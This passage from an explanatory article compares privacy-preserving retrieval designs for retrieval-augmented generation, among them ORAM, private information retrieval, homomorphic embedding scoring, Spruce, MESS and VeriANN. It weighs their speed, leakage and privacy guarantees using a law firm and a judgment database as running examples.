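The position map changes with every access, so separate copies can go out of date. Suppose the partner and a colleague each have a copy. The partner reads passage 63 on path 1, and the passage moves to leaf 2. The colleague's copy still lists leaf 1, so if they want the same passage, their software reads path 1 again and may not find it. The server has also seen two people read the same path in quick succession. In a tree with a million leaves, that would hardly ever happen by chance, so they probably wanted the same record.

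Reading a path also means decrypting every block on it. In the tree of height 20, a lawyer who fetched one passage could read up to 83 others, perhaps from matters that the firm must keep separate.

Giving every lawyer a private copy avoids both problems but multiplies the storage. The preprint's server used 78 GB for MS MARCO, so 50 copies would take about 3.9 TB. Every new document would also have to be added to every copy.

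A more practical arrangement is a trusted machine in the firm's office that holds the only position map and runs searches for everyone. It can check what each lawyer may read, and the cloud provider can't tell who asked. It would easily handle 250 questions a day at a second or so each, but the firm would have to secure it and keep it running. If the firm lost Path ORAM's position map, it could rebuild the map by downloading the tree, because each encrypted block includes its assigned leaf. Any blocks in the stash would need a separate backup.

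Onyx in effect moves that machine into the cloud. Everyone's questions go to the same TEE, which holds the only current map. Rathee and colleagues name company knowledge bases as one of Onyx's intended uses. The firm then doesn't have to run its own server, but it must trust the processor and the code inside the TEE. Onyx handles only the vector search, so the surrounding software would have to enforce each lawyer's permissions.

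None of these arrangements suits a commercial database of judgments, whose provider owns the records and serves thousands of unconnected customers. The customers could hardly share a secret position map, and the provider would want to keep control of its data. Private information retrieval fits better because it lets each customer fetch a record from an unencrypted collection without revealing which one.

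## Private information retrieval and search on encrypted numbers

Private information retrieval (PIR) lets a client fetch a record without revealing to the server which one it fetched. The records stay in place on the server, which can usually read them. Chor, Goldreich, Kushilevitz and Sudan introduced the problem in 1995. A client could also hide its choice by downloading the whole collection, so a PIR protocol is useful only if it transfers less data than that.

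### Fetching one judgment out of four

Suppose a database holds four judgments, represented here by the numbers 17, 42, 8 and 23, and a lawyer wants the third. The lawyer's software writes the selection vector (0, 0, 1, 0), encrypts each entry separately with homomorphic encryption and sends the four ciphertexts. The encryption is randomised, so the server can't tell the encrypted 1 from the encrypted 0s. It multiplies each judgment by the matching ciphertext and adds up the results:

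17·Enc(0) + 42·Enc(0) + 8·Enc(1) + 23·Enc(0) = Enc(8).

The server returns the sum, which only the lawyer can decrypt. A real judgment is a long series of numbers, so the server repeats the calculation for each number, using the same four ciphertexts.

The server has to process every judgment. If it could skip the second one and still answer correctly, the omission would reveal that the lawyer did not want that judgment. The same is true of a million records, so the server's work per request grows with the collection even when the client downloads very little.

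Two servers with identical copies can do this without homomorphic encryption, as long as they don't share the queries they receive. Hua and Xiao use this kind of PIR to fetch documents. The client might send the random string 1011 to one server and 1001, which differs only in the third place, to the other. The first server combines records 1, 3 and 4 with XOR, an operation in which anything combined with itself cancels out. The second combines records 1 and 4. When the client XORs the two replies, records 1 and 4 cancel and record 3 remains. Each server receives only a random string and processes about half the records.

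Preprocessing can do most of the work before the client has a question. The client or server still has to go through the whole collection, but one pass can serve many requests.

### From fetching to searching

A PIR request must specify a record's position, but the lawyer has only a question. *PIR-RAG* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) solves this by grouping similar documents into clusters and publishing the centre of each cluster. The client finds the centre closest to its question, requests that whole cluster through PIR, and ranks the documents itself. The server doesn't learn which cluster the client chose.

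On 5,000 web documents, a search took 16.8 seconds and scored 0.80 on NDCG, a measure of ranking quality where 1 is perfect. Graph traversal through PIR scored 0.90, probably because searching a single cluster often misses relevant documents in a neighbouring one. In a separate scaling test, the download reached 474 MB at the largest size, apparently also 5,000 items, which works out to about 95 KB per item. Most plain-text documents are smaller than that, so downloading the whole collection at this scale could be quicker and just as private.

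*Pacmann* (Zhou, Shi and Fanti, 2025) has the client traverse the graph itself and fetch each neighbourhood through PIR with preprocessing. It reached 90% of the quality of a leading non-private search, and the researchers tested it on up to 100 million vectors. *Pointing the Way, Hiding the Destination* (Hua, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that preprocessing at that size requires each client to download 59.6 GB during setup, store 2.9 GB, and exchange another 399 MB after every query to keep its stored data usable. An office that asks 250 questions a day would exchange about 100 GB a day for this upkeep alone.

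### Scoring encrypted embeddings

The arithmetic that selects a judgment can also compare embeddings. If a question's embedding is (3, 1) and a passage's is (2, 5), the client sends Enc(3) and Enc(1), and the server computes

2·Enc(3) + 5·Enc(1) = Enc(11),

which is the encrypted dot product. The server never sees the question or the score. Real embeddings contain fractions, so Hua and colleagues round each entry to a whole number between −127 and 127, which barely changes the ranking. They also pack up to 8,192 scores into one ciphertext.

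This version works only if the server can read the passage's embedding. If the embeddings are encrypted too, the server has to multiply ciphertexts by each other, which is slower.

Encrypting the numbers doesn't hide which passages the server compares with the question, and most designs compare only some passages to save time. Wang and colleagues' simplified version of Tiptoe, a private web search system, scored an encrypted question against the documents in one cluster. The client revealed the cluster to the server, just as it reveals its path through the graph in Li and colleagues' design. The client can hide its choice of cluster with an encrypted selection vector, but the server then has to process every cluster instead of just one.

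Homomorphic scoring is slow and transfers a lot of data even when it covers little of the corpus. *MESS* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline that scores a single padded cluster per search. It took 20 to 373 seconds and transferred 209 to 783 MB.

### Who can still read the corpus

Several of these systems are described as providing privacy for "the query" or for "both the query and documents". A law firm choosing a storage provider needs to know who each system hides the documents from.

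*RAGtime-PIANO* (Januszewicz, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines fully homomorphic encryption with PIR. The server scores an encrypted question against cluster centres, and the client then uses PIR to fetch the embeddings in the best clusters and the top documents. The paper describes the protocol as "fully secure", but its specific claim is that the database host does not learn the question, any distances or what the client retrieved. It does not claim to hide the documents from the host.

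Liang, Song and colleagues (2026) say that their system, *Pisces*, protects both the query and the documents. It combines search by meaning with keyword ranking. For search by meaning, a private filter selects candidates before the scoring, which takes more computation. For keyword ranking, a protocol called labelled private set intersection retrieves word counts without revealing the words in the question. Liang and colleagues report accuracy within 1.87% of unprotected search. But Hua and Xiao classify Pisces among systems where the provider holds the corpus. It protects the documents only from users who aren't entitled to them, so a firm that uploaded its files to a Pisces server would be letting the server read them.

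| System | Can the server read the corpus? | What the system is meant to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Pacmann | yes | the question |
| PIR-RAG | yes | the cluster the client chose |
| RAGtime-PIANO | yes | the question, distances and retrieved records |
| Pisces | yes | the question from the provider, and other documents from the user |
| Spruce | no | the question and corpus, except for a list of candidates |
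| MESS | no | the documents, and the exact embeddings and questions |

Only the last two suit an outsourced archive. *CoSecRAG* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also aims to protect both the database and the question, and notes that existing designs that split data into secret shares still have high overhead.

### Spruce: splitting the corpus between two servers

Spruce is Hua and Xiao's system, whose candidate lists, shuffling and decoys appeared earlier. The owner gives each document a 128-bit code, trained so that similar documents have codes that differ in few places. The owner then splits each code and embedding into two random-looking shares, one for each server. A search has four steps:

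1. The client computes a code for the question and sends each server one share of it.
2. The servers jointly count how many bits separate the question's code from every document's code. XORing the shares needs no communication, but counting the differing bits does.
3. The servers compare each count with a fixed limit, which the client supplies after calibrating it in advance on sample questions, and reveal which documents fall within it.
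4. The client collects the shares of those candidates' embeddings, ranks them exactly, and fetches the best documents through two-server PIR.

Each server learns the limit and the list of candidates, but not the ranking or the final choice.

A search of 5.42 million documents took 3.0 seconds when the servers had a 10-gigabit connection, 6.3 seconds at 1 gigabit and almost 40 seconds at 100 megabits. It transferred 486 MB, mostly between the servers. The ranking score was 97.8% of an exact search's, but the candidate list contained only 67% of the exact search's top ten. The score stayed high because many of the missing documents had not been marked as relevant by the test's human judges. A partner who needs every relevant settlement should probably not rely on the ranking score alone.

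A faster version first uses PIR to load 43 of 256 padded clusters into a temporary buffer that neither server can read. It cut the time on the largest corpus from 3.0 to 1.1 seconds and kept 93.9% to 97.3% of the ranking quality across four corpora. It also leaks less, because the servers see which buffer positions match but can't connect them to permanent records. Hua and Xiao don't describe shuffling the rows inside a cluster, so repeating a question would probably produce the same pattern of matches. The servers could then recognise the repeat without knowing which documents matched.

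Hua and Xiao's inference test covered only the full scan and assumed that the servers had no similar documents, known questions or labelled records. They acknowledge that servers with such knowledge could work out what the neighbourhoods they recover mean. Zhang and colleagues' topic attack does this when the server knows 1% of the labels, but nobody has reported running it on Spruce's candidate lists.

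If the two servers collude, they can reconstruct every code and embedding. The documents would stay encrypted under the client's key, but an attacker could try to recover text from the embeddings.

### A noisy code and a short list

Hua and colleagues, two of whom also wrote *Spruce*, designed a faster system for a single provider that owns its corpus, such as the database of judgments. They deliberately let the provider see a rough version of the question:

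1. The client turns the question into a 256-bit code, adding random noise first, and sends the code to the provider.
2. The provider lists the documents with the closest codes, typically 500 to 3,000 of them, and starts sending them in encrypted form.
3. The client sends the exact question embedding under homomorphic encryption, and the provider returns encrypted scores for the listed documents.
4. The client decrypts the scores and picks the best few.
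5. The client obtains the keys to those documents through oblivious transfer, a protocol that hides the choice from the provider and limits the client to the agreed number of keys.

The last step protects the provider's business. Plain PIR hides what a customer retrieves, but it can give them more than they paid for. PIR-RAG, for example, sends a whole cluster to a customer who may have paid for five documents. A customer could still work out a passage's embedding from its exact scores. The embedding has 768 numbers, so scores for 768 sufficiently different questions would be enough. The provider therefore has to limit how often each account can score the same passage.

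In one example, the question was who made the poppies at the Tower of London. The closest noisy codes belonged to passages about 10 Downing Street, Anzac Day and the Eiffel Tower. The passage with the answer ranked 1,439th by code, and encrypted scoring moved it up to fifth.

Searching a million passages with a list of about 2,000 candidates took 0.82 seconds over a 100-megabit connection and kept 99% of the ranking quality. Hua and colleagues also tested the model's answers, which few of these studies do. On 500 questions, with lists of 3,000 candidates, the model gave exactly the right answer 50.0% of the time, the same as with an unprotected search.

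The privacy guarantee is much weaker than the speed might suggest. It uses differential privacy, which limits how much the server's observations can favour one question over another. If q and q′ are two similar questions,

P(observation | q) ≤ e^ε · P(observation | q′).

A small ε means that the server learns little. The main setting here is ε = 64 for questions whose codes differ by about one bit. Because e⁶⁴ is about 6 × 10²⁷, the resulting bound rules out almost nothing. Hua and colleagues argue that noise can block reconstruction even when the bound is loose, so they measured the protection directly. Their attack came close to the original text in 92% of cases when given the exact embedding, 59% when given the code without noise, and 25% when given the code with noise.

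The noise did much less to hide the topic. A classifier of news topics scored 0.89 out of 1 on the exact embeddings and 0.85 on the noisy codes. Hua and colleagues acknowledge that questions on different topics remain distinguishable, because they have to retrieve different documents. A provider that can read its own corpus could also look at what the 2,000 listed judgments have in common.

These tests used one code at a time. The guarantee weakens in proportion to the number of searches, so five related questions at ε = 64 have a combined bound of 320. Repeating a question exactly adds no further loss, because the client reuses the same noisy code. A reworded question gets fresh noise, and a language model that searches again after reading the first results will often reword its question. The provider could then compare the lists and see which documents keep appearing. Hua and colleagues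 count the lists and the links between searches as leakage, but their attacks used neither.

### MESS: noise in the index as well

Cui and colleagues apply noise to a corpus that the client outsources to one server. The client produces a binary code for each embedding and flips each bit with a small probability. To make up for the errors, it places each item in 16 of 64 HNSW graphs, with a different code and fresh noise in each. The server searches all 64 graphs and returns encrypted candidates, which the client decrypts and ranks exactly.

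The server sees the noisy codes, the graphs, the search paths and the candidates. Cui and colleagues use "access-pattern privacy" to mean a bound on what the accesses reveal, and say they don't aim to hide accesses the way oblivious RAM does.

On 8.8 million web passages, MESS took 0.13 seconds on a local network and 6.0 seconds on a distant 400-megabit connection, and transferred 18 MB. Its ranking score was within 0.03 of ordinary HNSW's. Cui and colleagues measured 7.8 seconds for Compass, the graph search over oblivious RAM, on the same distant connection. But Compass's designers reported at most 1.28 seconds at that speed, which would make Compass faster than MESS for a distant user, as well as more private.

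Each item appears in 16 graphs, so the server gets 16 noisy versions of it. If the server could match all 16, ε for pairs of similar embeddings would be between 200 and 410. Cui and colleagues tested such matching, starting from one known version and labels for a fifth of the background items. Their best attacks matched enough versions to reach an ε of 32 to 78. Even a single version gave an ε of at least 24, which allows the probability of a given output to differ by a factor of about 40 billion between two similar embeddings. The data may still be hard to recover in practice, but the formal guarantee is too weak to support that conclusion.

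They ran no equivalent test on searches, arguing that the search path depends only on the noisy codes and so can't reveal more than the codes do. That is correct, but it doesn't establish how much the codes reveal. To disguise repeated questions, the client stores one noisy version of each question and adds fresh noise each time it sends the question. If the fresh noise flips 8% of the bits, two submissions of the same question differ in about 2 × 0.08 × 0.92, or 15%, of their bits, while unrelated questions differ in about half. With 64 codes of 128 bits per search, the server could probably recognise repeats easily, although the paper claims it can't link them.

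The table compares the four designs. The tests used different machines, networks and measures of quality, so small differences mean little.

| System | Records | Quality | Time per search | Data moved | What the server sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIR-RAG | 5,000 | NDCG of 0.80 | 16.8 s | up to 474 MB | an encrypted request |
| Spruce, full scan | 5.42 million | 97.8% of exact search | 3.0 s at 10 Gbps | 486 MB | a list of candidates |
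| Hua and colleagues | 1 million | 99% of exact search | 0.82 s at 100 Mbps | about 9 MB | a noisy code and a list of candidates |
| MESS | 8.8 million | within 0.03 of HNSW | 6.0 s at 400 Mbps | 18 MB | noisy codes, search paths and candidates |

### Servers that alter results

All four designs assume that the server follows the protocol, even if it tries to learn from what it sees. A dishonest server could leave out the one settlement that contradicts the rest, and the model would answer from what remained. It could also use errors to learn secrets. In the four-judgment example, if the server corrupted the second judgment and the lawyer's software then reported an error, the server would know that the lawyer had wanted that judgment.

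Hui, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Practical and Verifiable Encrypted Vector Search for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, address both problems with a system called VeriANN. It splits the work between two servers that must not collude. The owner first publishes a short fingerprint of the encrypted index. For each question, the servers use PIR to look up groups of similar records, count how often each record appears, and select the top k. They do all of this inside a protected computation that also checks for tampering. The client then compares a single hash with the published fingerprint.

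Hui and colleagues report latencies on the order of seconds for corpora of about a million records, and the checking adds little overhead. They say that VeriANN reveals nothing non-public about the database beyond what the top-k identifiers imply. The client still has to fetch the passages privately.

Other verifiable systems protect less or take longer. According to Hua and colleagues, a single-server scheme by Tremblay Thibault and colleagues hides the question and proves the scores correct, but takes minutes to answer each query over a million passages. Atlas, another 2026 system, proves that a server searched an HNSW index correctly, but the server sees the question in plain text.

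A valid proof shows only that the server ran the agreed search on the agreed index. If that search is approximate and misses a relevant settlement, the proof will still pass.
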